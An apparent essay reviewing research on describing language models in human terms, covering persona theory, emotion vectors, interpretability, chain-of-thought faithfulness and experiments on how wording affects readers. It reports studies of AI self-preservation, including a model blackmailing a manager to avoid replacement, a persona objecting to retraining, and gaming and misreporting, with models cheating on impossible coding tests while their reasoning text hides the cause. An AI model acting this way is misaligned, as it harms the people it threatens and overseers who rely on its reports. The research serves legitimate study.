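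Other behaviour fits less well. Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that get models to comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to imagine gibberish persuading a character. Marks and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the network's limits. An author who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write scientists who say so, and the gibberish affects the network rather as alcohol would affect an author.

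These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour supports it while other behaviour counts as poor execution. Marks and colleagues say that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would count against the theory, but such text would be hard to recognise without looking inside the model.

Marks and colleagues report one experiment that might reveal such a purpose. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice. In the message, a coin flip would decide between a harmless dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water, and the text stopped just before the result. The model continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning script 1% of the time. In many variants of this test, the base model usually gave the two results about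 equal probability. The assistant persona wasn't speaking, so either its traits had leaked into text written for someone else or the network had acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues accept that the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

They recommend anthropomorphic reasoning about the persona but are wary of ascribing beliefs and goals to the network. In a story that a base model continued, a man called David gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. We can say what David wants without supposing that the network wants anything. Someone who knows that the persona objects to harmful requests can predict that it will also object to retraining that would make it comply. Developers can reason about training as parents do about raising children. Praising a child for bullying teaches him to bully, while praising him for playing a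 bully in the school play teaches him to act.

This is a good argument about prediction, but it doesn't make the persona a communicative agent. David's reference goes to an employer who exists only in the story, whereas the assistant's words reach a real user, who may act on them. The theory doesn't explain how a character could itself tell her something, which is different from a network producing text in which a character tells her something.

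### A vector named "desperate"

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for what emotion words might refer to. They began with 171 words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its close synonyms. They recorded the network's internal state, the list of numbers it computes for each token, as it processed the stories. Then they calculated a vector for each emotion:

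vector for "desperate" = average state over "desperate" stories − average state over all emotions

They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues. The resulting vector is a direction in which the network's state can move. Researchers can measure how far the state lies in that direction while the model processes any text. They can also add some of the vector to the state or subtract some from it, which they call steering.

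The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, two messages from a user who said he felt great after taking Tylenol differed only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector was more active for the 8,000-milligram message, which describes an overdose.

In the experiment with the most striking results, the model plays Alex, an assistant in a fictional office, and reads emails revealing that a new system will soon replace it and that the manager in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised that this was a test. The table shows how often the early version used blackmail when they steered it at a strength of 5% of the typical size of its internal state.

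| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

A similar pattern appeared in seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when strongly steered away from "desperate" and in about 70% when strongly steered towards it.

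If we apply McDermott's renaming test and call the vector G0034, every number in the table stays the same. So the experiments show that the vector affects behaviour, but not that "desperate" is the right name for it. Sofroniew and colleagues chose the names before they had any results, and a list of other words would have produced other vectors. They acknowledge this, and mention hunger and physical soreness as concepts one could extract in the same way. They also found that the vectors vary mainly by how pleasant and how intense the emotion is, as human emotions do in psychological studies. They didn't find this surprising, since much simpler language software might show the same structure.

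The name "desperate" is useful if it helps us predict what the vector will do. To some extent it does, since people take desperate measures when they are desperate, and calm people are less likely to. The vector also became active in a long programming session when the model produced text about having already used 501,000 tokens of its budget. But "short of time" or "out of options" might predict these results equally well. Some of the other vectors were less predictable. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, while steering away from "nervous" increased it. Steering slightly towards "angry" increased it too, but with strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the manager with. We can explain each of these results in human terms afterwards, but such explanations are weak evidence for the labels. A better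 test would compare how well "desperate" and rival labels such as "urgent" predict new results.

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people feeling an emotion and that the network produces using internal representations of emotion concepts. They deny that this implies any subjective experience, and add that the mechanisms may be very different from those in people. Their results support this caution, because the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories, and so aren't specific to the assistant.

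The vectors also don't seem to record a lasting mood. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to detect emotions that a speaker has but isn't showing. Choosing among 15 emotions, it was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of test dialogue. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they doubted that it had found a lasting state. The network may instead retrieve the relevant emotion from earlier text when it needs it. Saying "Claude was desperate" therefore goes beyond their findings, which support something closer to "the concept of desperation affected what Claude wrote".

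Several earlier teams had found emotion vectors in language models and used them to change the tone of the output, and one of those teams also found that the vectors were arranged by pleasantness and intensity. These findings support the existence of such vectors, but not their reported effects on blackmail and cheating. Even if those effects are confirmed, they are better evidence of what a model will do than of whether it can speak. If a "guilty" vector were active when an assistant apologised for naming the wrong author, we could infer that the concept of guilt had influenced the apology, but not that anyone felt guilty or owed the user an apology.

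### Concepts that come before the output

Anyone who holds the instrumental view and thinks that models speak needs them to have contents that exist before the words and explain them. The best evidence for such contents comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They calculated how a tiny change in the network's state partway through its layers would alter its state at the last layer, where it chooses the next token. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

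J = average of ∂(final state at this or a later token) / ∂(middle state at this token)

J is a table of numbers, called a Jacobian, that translates a middle state into its typical effect on what the model will output. Applying the network's last step to the translated state gives a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce at some point, whether or not it produces them this time. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the state that a few such words can describe.

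Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider component with one for "ant", the top answer became 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the network used "spider" before it had worked out the number, and that the spider component did not simply contain some of the number 8.

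In another experiment, the model wrote a second line to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night." The lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of that line, which then ended "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made the line end "morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. The model was still predicting each word, but its prediction depended on a word it had not yet reached, whereas the Hedgehog Review essay held that a model has nothing in view before it finds each word by prediction.

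These contents exist before the output and help to explain it, which is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention. It doesn't follow that they exist before *language*, because the lens identifies contents by the words they make more likely, and only for concepts that have a single token of their own. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered in Chinese, but the lens also showed the English word "big". So the content wasn't tied to the language of the reply, but the lens could still display it only as a word. The experiment doesn't show whether the content is an idea, as Locke would have called it, or a word that nobody has said aloud, as Herder would have.

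The J-space is also a small part of what the network computes. It held only 6–7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but that part largely determined the model's answers about which concept it was representing. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%.

A good deal of fluent text doesn't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists fluent speech and simple recall among the things that don't involve the J-space. But swapping "France" for "China" there did change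 the model's answer about the capital, and 76 of 192 swaps like this one succeeded. So it isn't clear whether a sentence like "Madrid is the capital of Spain" depends on the J-space, and its fluency isn't evidence that it does.

The term "global workspace" is itself borrowed from a theory of human consciousness, which holds that we become aware of something when it enters a system that many specialised processes in the brain can use. Anthropic invited two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues welcome the study as a landmark, though Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the theory. The two also point out that Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and little of the self-sustaining activity that keeps a thought going in the brain. Gurnee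 and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Outsiders have begun to check the work. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, and Hugging Face's blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on another open model. These checks matter more than praise from two of the theory's developers, but they cover only part of the study.

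### Does "thinking" text report the thinking?

Many assistants now write a long intermediate text before they answer, often labelled "thinking". In 2025 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues argued against calling this text "thoughts". They say the name suggests human-like steps and so misleads researchers about how the models work. The dispute is partly about whether the text helps produce the answer and partly about whether it accurately describes how the model reached it.

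Writing out its steps does seem to help a model, much as scrap paper helps people. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest J-space contents, Claude's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They suggest that the written steps held what the network would otherwise have had to keep in its internal state.

A model's thinking text isn't a reliable report of how it reaches its answer. When asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its thinking text that this was correct. It then began its answer with "No", called the sum incorrect, and reversed itself in the next line. The "No" didn't come from the reasoning in the thinking text. Marks and colleagues attribute it to a strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Other researchers have documented similar reversals in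 several companies' assistants.

The steering experiments show that a model's text can also leave out a cause of its behaviour. On one of the impossible programming tasks, steering towards "desperate" raised cheating from 30% of runs to 100%. In the example Sofroniew and colleagues print, the model's text reads like that of a methodical programmer who has spotted a useful formula. We know the steering was one cause of the cheating because the researchers applied it, but a reader would not have guessed it from this text. Steering away from "calm" had the same effect on cheating but left visible signs, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

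People also misreport their reasoning, as the readers of the crime report did when they credited the statistics. Dehaene and colleagues make this comparison too, and cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. Since people think despite giving unreliable reports, we have reason not to treat a model's unreliable reports as proof that nothing is thinking. We also have reason not to read "thinking" text as a transcript. "Working", as in a mathematics exam, would be a better name, because examiners know that a pupil can write it to fit an answer he got some other way.

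### What the network represents about the user

A communicative intention is an intention about a hearer, so evidence about how a network represents the user bears on it more directly than evidence that the network represents "spider" or "desperate". Shanahan denied that his imaginary system BOT could know there was a person at the other end of the conversation.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the network represents the current speaker's emotions and the other party's with different vectors. The state of the emotion vectors just before a reply begins predicts the reply's tone better than their state at the end of the user's message does (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59), so the network isn't simply echoing the user's mood. But it handled dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" in much the same way, as a novelist keeps track of any two characters, so the separate vectors alone don't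 show that it is addressing anybody.

Gurnee and colleagues compared an assistant with its base model on nine messages in which a user mentions a recent death while asking something practical, such as how to preserve a relative's letters. Both models offered condolences. In the assistant, words like "sorry" and "grief" ranked near the top of the lens's list while the network was still processing the user's message, whereas in the base model they mostly appeared only once the reply had begun. Post-training therefore seems to make the network process what a user writes as something the assistant will respond to. Nine messages are few, and only one assistant was compared with its base model in this way, although the same pattern appeared with other kinds of message.

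Sofroniew and colleagues summarise work by other teams, who found that models represent a user's age, gender and social class, and that changing these representations changes the replies. One team also altered a network's representation of who believes what, which changed the network's performance on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. A network that adjusts its output to its representation of the user does part of what a speaker does, and these findings make it harder to claim that nothing in the network corresponds to a hearer.

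Grice's analysis also requires the speaker to intend that the hearer recognise what the speaker is trying to do. To look for such an intention, researchers could find the network's representation of whether the user will see the point of a reply, change only that, and check whether the model rewords the reply to make the point plainer. None of the experiments described here does this. A positive result would be much better evidence of a communicative intention than a vector for any emotion. It still couldn't show that the user may hold the assistant to what it told her, because that depends on other people as well as on the network.

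## How researchers write about models and what the wording does to readers

Sofroniew and colleagues called one vector "desperate", and most people who hear of it will learn that name before any of the numbers. How much this matters depends on how common such wording is and what it does to readers. Researchers have counted human-like wording in hundreds of thousands of abstracts, but only a few have tested its effects on people.

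### Counting human-like wording

Counting verbs such as "think" would miss "the model struggles with long documents", which also makes the model sound like a person. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, avoid word lists by having another language model judge each sentence. Their software finds a sentence about a technical object, such as a model or a system, and blanks out the words that refer to it. A language model called RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, then gives a probability for each word that could go in the blank. The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

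A = ln(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun))

Human pronouns include "he" and "she", and non-human ones include "it". Suppose an abstract mentions a model in two sentences, and RoBERTa gives them these probabilities, which are made up for this example.

| Sentence | Human pronoun | Non-human pronoun | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (blank) struggles with long documents | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 1.10 |
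| We tested (blank) on 500 documents | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −3.00 |

A score of 0 means the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely. Cheng and colleagues average the scores, so this abstract gets −0.95. Their random sample of real sentences averaged −3.28, so in a typical sentence a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one.

To check the measure, two members of the team read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked those they found anthropomorphic. The sentences they marked were more likely than the others to score above average. Oddly, though, the published high-scoring examples include one whose writer warns against anthropomorphism by saying that large language models "don't actually think", and the low-scoring examples include a sentence about AI models that can mimic human cognition. The score is based on RoBERTa's predictions of whether a person would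 fit in the blank, not on whether the writer credits a machine with a mind.

Cheng and colleagues scored about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and about 55,000 in computational linguistics, for anthropomorphic language. The average score rose in both collections, and papers about language models scored higher than others. Part of the rise in the larger collection came from a change in what people study. Among its ten most popular fields, only machine learning's scores rose over time, and that field also grew. News headlines about the papers scored higher than the abstracts but showed no clear rise over the period.

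Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, extended the count to the end of 2024. They called an abstract anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above 0, so the invented abstract would qualify despite its average of −0.95. They analysed the 158,847 papers that mention a system, network or model, out of more than 200,000 computer science papers posted in 2023 and 2024. The anthropomorphic share rose from 34% to 40% in those two years. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In computational linguistics, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Ibrahim and Cheng describe this increase as about 150%, although the rounded figures give 120%.

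The percentages from the two collections are hard to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues found that language research was the most anthropomorphic of the large fields, yet only 11% of computational linguistics abstracts counted as anthropomorphic in 2022, compared with 34% of computer science abstracts a month later. The trend within each collection is therefore more informative than the percentages.

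Because one sentence is enough for an abstract to qualify, the share also depends on how often abstracts mention a model. If each mention had a 10% chance of scoring above 0, an abstract with three mentions would qualify 27% of the time and one with five would qualify 41% of the time, so the share could rise without any change in how people write each sentence. The averages that Cheng and colleagues calculated don't have this problem, and they rose too, but they stop in 2023.

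Ibrahim and Cheng also list the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences. The list includes "understand", "excel" and "mislead", but also "train", "prompt" and "require". "Prompt" is the field's ordinary word for giving a model input. Some of the increase may therefore have occurred only because more people now write about training and prompting models.

Even a perfect count of anthropomorphic words couldn't show what the writers believe. Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to write that a model's performance is poor in some setting, rather than that the model "struggles", but a writer may well have chosen "struggles" because it is shorter. A count also can't show that a word led anyone to choose one experiment over another, since an earlier view of models may have led to both the word and the choice.

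### Five assumptions about how models should work

Ibrahim and Cheng think the wording matters less than the assumptions that come with it. They describe five assumptions, one for each stage of a model's development and use, and collect research that doesn't rely on them.

| Stage | Assumption | One alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Methods that suit people are best for models | Give the network bytes, the numerical codes in which computers store text, instead of words and word fragments |
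| Alignment, or making models safe and helpful | A model should reason about human values and apply them | Keep its outputs within fixed bounds, as engineers do with control systems |
| Evaluation | Tests of human ability also measure a model's ability | Design tests around the effects of next-token training, such as sensitivity to how common a task was in the training data |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgements and motives | Treat a deceptive reply as role play in a particular context, and look for its source in the training |
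| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Offer structured forms and suggested inputs instead of an empty chat box |

They argue that the field relies too heavily on human comparisons and explores other approaches too little. They don't want researchers to give up these comparisons, which they credit with helping to produce chain-of-thought prompting and training on human feedback.

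The table is a useful list of things to try, but weaker evidence that human terms have held research back. Ibrahim and Cheng say that developers split text into word fragments partly because this feels natural to people. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make nearly the opposite complaint, that the software cuts text for efficiency and often ignores units of meaning. If they are right, developers could have chosen this method without thinking of the network as a reader.

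Ibrahim and Cheng doubt that a model has to reason in words, as it does in chain of thought. They cite *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, which feeds the network's last internal state back in as its next input without turning it into a word. The paper keeps the human verb "reason" even though it abandons the human method of reasoning in words. This shows that researchers can use the verb and still explore other methods, though one case doesn't show that the verb never narrows anyone's thinking.

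"Hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, may be a better example. Ibrahim and Cheng cite research that found hallucinated text richer in narrative, and so possibly useful for creative work. A researcher who thinks of the text as a symptom is less likely to look for uses. But someone who asks a model why her basil is wilting wants the false statements gone whatever they are called, and that demand would probably have led to much the same research into reducing them.

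In the 1990s, Agre made a similar claim about AI designers. Ibrahim and Cheng have more examples than he did but, like him, they have no group of researchers to compare who worked on the same problems using different language.

### Words that AI and brain science share

Some human terms have become so technical that specialists hardly notice where they came from. "Attention", for instance, names the step in which a network mixes information from other tokens into each token's numbers. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Nobre wrote about such terms in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024). As the title suggests, people describe computers in psychological terms and minds in computational ones. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) cites the article's warning about "conceptual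 borrowing" and gives "attention", "memory" and "hallucination" as examples of technical names that recall cognitive science.

A network's attention step calculates a weight for each token it can draw on, makes the weights add up to 1, and mixes the tokens' information in those proportions. This resembles human attention in that giving more weight to one token leaves less for the rest, just as a person who follows one conversation at a party misses most of the others. But nothing in the calculation corresponds to being alert or losing interest. The name is unlikely to mislead an engineer who can write down the formula, but a reader who has only the name may fill in its meaning from what they know of human attention, like Locke's child, who has noticed only the colour of gold and so uses the word "gold" for that colour.

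Psychologists also borrow words from computing to describe people, which is easier to overlook. They often say that people encode, store and retrieve memories, as computers do with files. Someone who thinks of memory this way will find it natural to say that a network remembers. The resemblance may be real, but the shared words are poor evidence for it, because people had already described the brain as a kind of computer before they compared the computer with the brain.

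### Who gets called an agent

Companies now sell some of their systems as "agents". In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) examine how AI researchers have written about agency since the mid-1990s. They object to the idea that agency is a quantity inside a system and that newer models have more of it. As an example, they discuss a much-cited 2023 paper on the harms of systems with "increasing agency". They say the paper never defines agency directly.

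Timaite and Castelle regard agency as a status that people give one another and that comes with being answerable for one's actions. They draw on studies of languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can show whether a speaker sees somebody as the agent of what happened. On this view, an engineer who wants to know whether a model is an agent has to find out who treats it as one, and in what circumstances, as well as examine the model itself.

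Timaite and Castelle argue that companies have a motive for encouraging people to treat models as agents, because a company whose product supposedly acts for itself can blame the product when something goes wrong. They don't measure whether the wording shifts blame, but their argument suggests that people who read that a system acts should hold its makers less responsible than people who read that a company uses the system to act.

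### Changing the wording and little else

The direct way to test such predictions is to describe the same system in different words to similar people. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) did this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, such as two language tutors or two self-driving vehicles. They wrote two pitches of fewer than 80 words for each product, one human-like and one plain. In the human-like pitches, products knew and decided things, acted with some independence, had neurons, or told users things. For each pair, participants saw a human-like pitch for one product and a plain pitch for the other, randomly assigned, and chose which product to trust.

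Inie and colleagues found that people had no overall preference for products described in human-like wording. If that wording increased trust, people would have chosen those products more than half the time. Of gender, age, education, socioeconomic status and computer knowledge, only age was associated with a preference for one kind of wording.

This result may hide a small effect. In the first of the experiment's two studies, two pairs of pitches used verbs of thinking and knowing. When participants chose which product in these pairs they would trust for themselves, they picked the one with human-like wording 363 times out of 642 (57%). In the second study, Inie and colleagues gave each kind of wording to different products so as not to rely on a single set of pitches. They concluded that the combination of product and wording mattered more than human-like wording in general. The products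 were imaginary, so participants were predicting their own trust, and they might act differently with a real product.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) proposes that the broad label given to an automated system also affects how people judge it, and points out that experimenters have been careless about which label they use. Researchers studying medical decisions have told participants about "a computer program", "a well-trained algorithm" or a computer "capable of artificial intelligence". If the wording does affect people's judgements, two experiments on the same question could get different results because their instructions used different labels.

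Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran the most thorough test of wording so far. They took seven or eight pages from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy, and edited each set into a human-like version and a plain one. Both versions state that nobody fully understands the models, but the human-like one refers to how they "think and make the decisions they do" and the plain one to "the mechanisms behind them".

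The participants were paid adults in the United States. They answered questions about AI, read one set of articles and answered more questions. Hou and colleagues excluded people who did badly on a reading test. This left 366 people who had read human-like wording and 352 who had read plain wording. Another 97 had read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Without this last group, a finding of no effect could have meant that people's views on AI don't change within an hour, whatever they read.

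Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it makes one. This lets researchers distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence.

The articles about catastrophe clearly changed some opinions. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for a change in people's view of AI's effect on society and 37 for a change in their confidence in safety testing. Whether the wording was human-like or plain made much less difference. Across both technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI will become as good as human teachers. For language models alone, the data favoured no effect on seven measures, were inconclusive on five, and showed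 weak evidence of an effect on the measure about teachers. With 13 measures, one weak result could easily be chance.

The study also tests the prediction about blame. The human-like articles called recommendation systems "smart engines which make predictions", while the plain ones described "algorithms that companies use to make predictions". This is close to the change in wording that worries Timaite and Castelle. Before and after reading, participants ranked a system's user, its developer and the system itself by responsibility for various harms. For both recommendation systems and language models, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording had no effect on the developer's ranking. However, the articles weren't about products sold as autonomous agents, and a ranking of three parties can't register a small shift in blame.

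Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about mental verbs. Even the plain articles contained some human-like wording, such as "deep learning models" and "today's AI boom", so the experiment didn't test the effect of removing such wording altogether. And none of the 13 measures covered whether readers believed that the systems think, understand or mean what they say. The experiment would therefore have missed a reader who became more inclined to believe that a model thinks but kept the same views on jobs and safety testing.

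Hou and colleagues also tested whether readers adopt the wording. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a person chatting with a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like expressions in the descriptions. People who had read about catastrophe used more of them afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but its Bayes factor was 2.7, lower than the 2.9 they call weak elsewhere in the same analysis. For the articles about language models, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings by a factor of 18.

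### Telling people that a model is a companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked the questions about minds that Hou and colleagues left out. In November 2024 they showed people either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. The 470 participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

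| Average rating | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering or reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, a group that also included having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| How human-like the models are | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the ratings by about half a point, except for bodily capacities, but its viewers still put emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. Participants were ready to credit the models with reasoning whichever video they saw. Freire and colleagues note that psychologists often separate attributing agency, such as planning, from attributing experience, such as pain. These ratings show why a single question about whether people think AI has a mind would be hard to interpret.

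People who watched the machine or tool videos didn't give lower ratings than people who watched nothing. This is evidence against the idea that plainer descriptions would correct people's beliefs. One short video may not be enough to change what people already think, or they may not have held the beliefs it was meant to correct.

Crediting a model with more of a mind also didn't mean trusting it more. People who watched the companion video trusted the models' output less than people who watched the tool video, with average ratings of 4.31 and 4.77. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues gave another 604 people difficult factual questions, along with prepared answers from an invented system called Theta. Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no clear difference overall. But when Theta's answers contradicted themselves, people who had watched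 the machine video accepted them 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. Learning how a model produces text may have made them more alert to its mistakes.

The main finding replicated in this second group, with the companion video again raising ratings of mental capacities. For the ten capacities that both surveys covered, the average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 over the nine months, while the average for emotional ones stayed at about 2.2. The models improved during that time, so people weren't simply crediting more capable systems with more of a mind. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. They also selected participants differently the second time, asking how often people used language models instead of how much they knew about AI, which could account for some of the difference.

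Chen and colleagues studied the effects of public messages by changing what videos claimed about language models, so their result is weak evidence about verbs. A viewer who heard that a model can be a companion with intentions, and then rated it higher on having intentions, believed what she was told. The articles about catastrophe probably worked in the same way. Hou and colleagues changed the wording but kept the claims mostly the same, and they found little response.

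How a chatbot talks may influence people more than how others describe it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people take part in more than 2,000 exchanges with chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth, and signs that the chatbot grasped the user's point of view, predicted both how human-like people found it and how much they trusted it. Competence predicted trust but not how human-like the chatbot seemed, which is a further reason to treat trust and anthropomorphism separately. No single experiment has compared the effects of how a chatbot talks and how others describe it, though, so their relative size is uncertain.

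Ferrario and colleagues give a reason to expect conversation to affect users separately from how the model is described. They imagine a popular teacher of insect biology who has to teach the history of music after a summer's hurried reading. He gives confident, vague answers and his students respond as they would to an expert, so together they create an impression of expertise he doesn't have, without anyone first describing him as an expert. Similarly, a user might come to treat a chatbot as a doctor or a friend because of how their conversations go, even if she had read only plain descriptions of how it works.

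### Did readers fail to notice, and were any of them experts?

Hou and colleagues mostly found no influence from wording on readers, at least within one session, but they point out that small effects might build up over years of reading. Readers of technology news see "the model thinks" many times a week, and no experiment has followed people long enough to measure the effect of that repetition.

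The companion video did influence people, but it was hardly hidden, since participants had to write down something they had learned from it. When Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities the video mentioned, ratings of the other 35 had still risen, so viewers had gone beyond what it told them. They may have done so consciously, because someone who believes that a system has intentions has some reason to think it has beliefs too.

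Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked their readers what had influenced them. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report asking this. Inie and colleagues invited participants to explain their choices. Whichever wording they had read, people wrote about how much was at stake, about which product was the lesser evil and about preferring humans. Since the wording had no general effect on their choices, we have little reason to think it influenced them in a way their explanations left out.

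Experts are almost entirely missing from this research. Chen and colleagues excluded people who knew a lot about AI or had studied computer science, and Hou and colleagues recruited from the general public. Inie and colleagues came closest to testing experts by comparing participants by computer knowledge, but someone can know a lot about computers without having trained a language model. Ibrahim and Cheng write that anthropomorphism is automatic even in people with technical expertise. They cite a 1999 study of whether people are polite to computers, which doesn't show whether descriptions of computers mislead people.

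An experiment on experts would not be hard to design. Researchers could read the same results in one of two wordings, "the model believes" or "the model's output changes when", and then say what they thought the model could do, which experiment they would run next, and whether the wording had affected their answers. The main obstacle is finding enough researchers. If the effect were as small as the one Thibodeau and Boroditsky found in 2015, the experiment would need about 660 researchers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

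Cheng and colleagues recommend that the Association for Computational Linguistics ask authors to disclose what they have done to avoid misleading anthropomorphism, or ask reviewers to consider it. A large conference has enough researchers to test the effect of asking authors. The organisers could ask a randomly chosen half of them for this disclosure, then check whether the request changed the wording of the papers and whether reviewers judged the models in them to be less capable.

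## How words from and about models change speech, models and rules

The claim that language configures the world is hard to test, because people usually meet a new way of talking together with the new thing it describes. Language models give researchers two unusual chances to test it. ChatGPT favours certain ordinary words, such as "delve", so researchers can check whether people have started saying them. Developers also train models on text that includes a lot of writing about AI, so researchers can change that writing and see whether the trained model behaves differently. Both kinds of study concern causes and effects, so they don't bear on the reading of the claim as a promise of support.

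### "Delve" in podcasts

The word "delve" in an essay may have come from ChatGPT, and the person who signed the essay may never use it herself. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore studied unscripted speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. The latest version of their study draws on about 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept only episodes that had at least two people talking to each other and that a trained classifier labelled as spontaneous, which left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

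To find words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, researchers had OpenAI's models polish abstracts, emails, student essays and other texts written before ChatGPT existed, and compared how often each word occurred in the originals and the polished versions. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models, and "showcase", "boast", "intricacies" and "meticulous" also scored highly.

A word might have become more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for some other reason. Yakura and colleagues therefore estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT. They built a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and chose the weights so that the mixture matched the word's history before the release. The estimated effect in a given month is the gap between the two:

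gap = log₁₀(share of episodes containing the word) − log₁₀(share expected from the mixture)

A gap of 0.1, for example, means about 26% more episodes contain the word than expected. The table gives the results for "delve" as percentages.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | After the later decline |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
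| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all topics | +9% | −35% |

The rise is well supported for science and technology, less certain for education and business, and weak for all topics combined. In sports podcasts, "delve" became slightly less common. Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the expected level. By then the press and social media had made the word known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models had begun to use it less. Yakura and colleagues think both may have contributed to the fall. If speakers dropped the word because it sounded like ChatGPT, they had noticed its influence and could resist it.

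Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", lasted longer. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts and 8 became less common. Thirteen of the rises and two of the falls were clearly different from zero.

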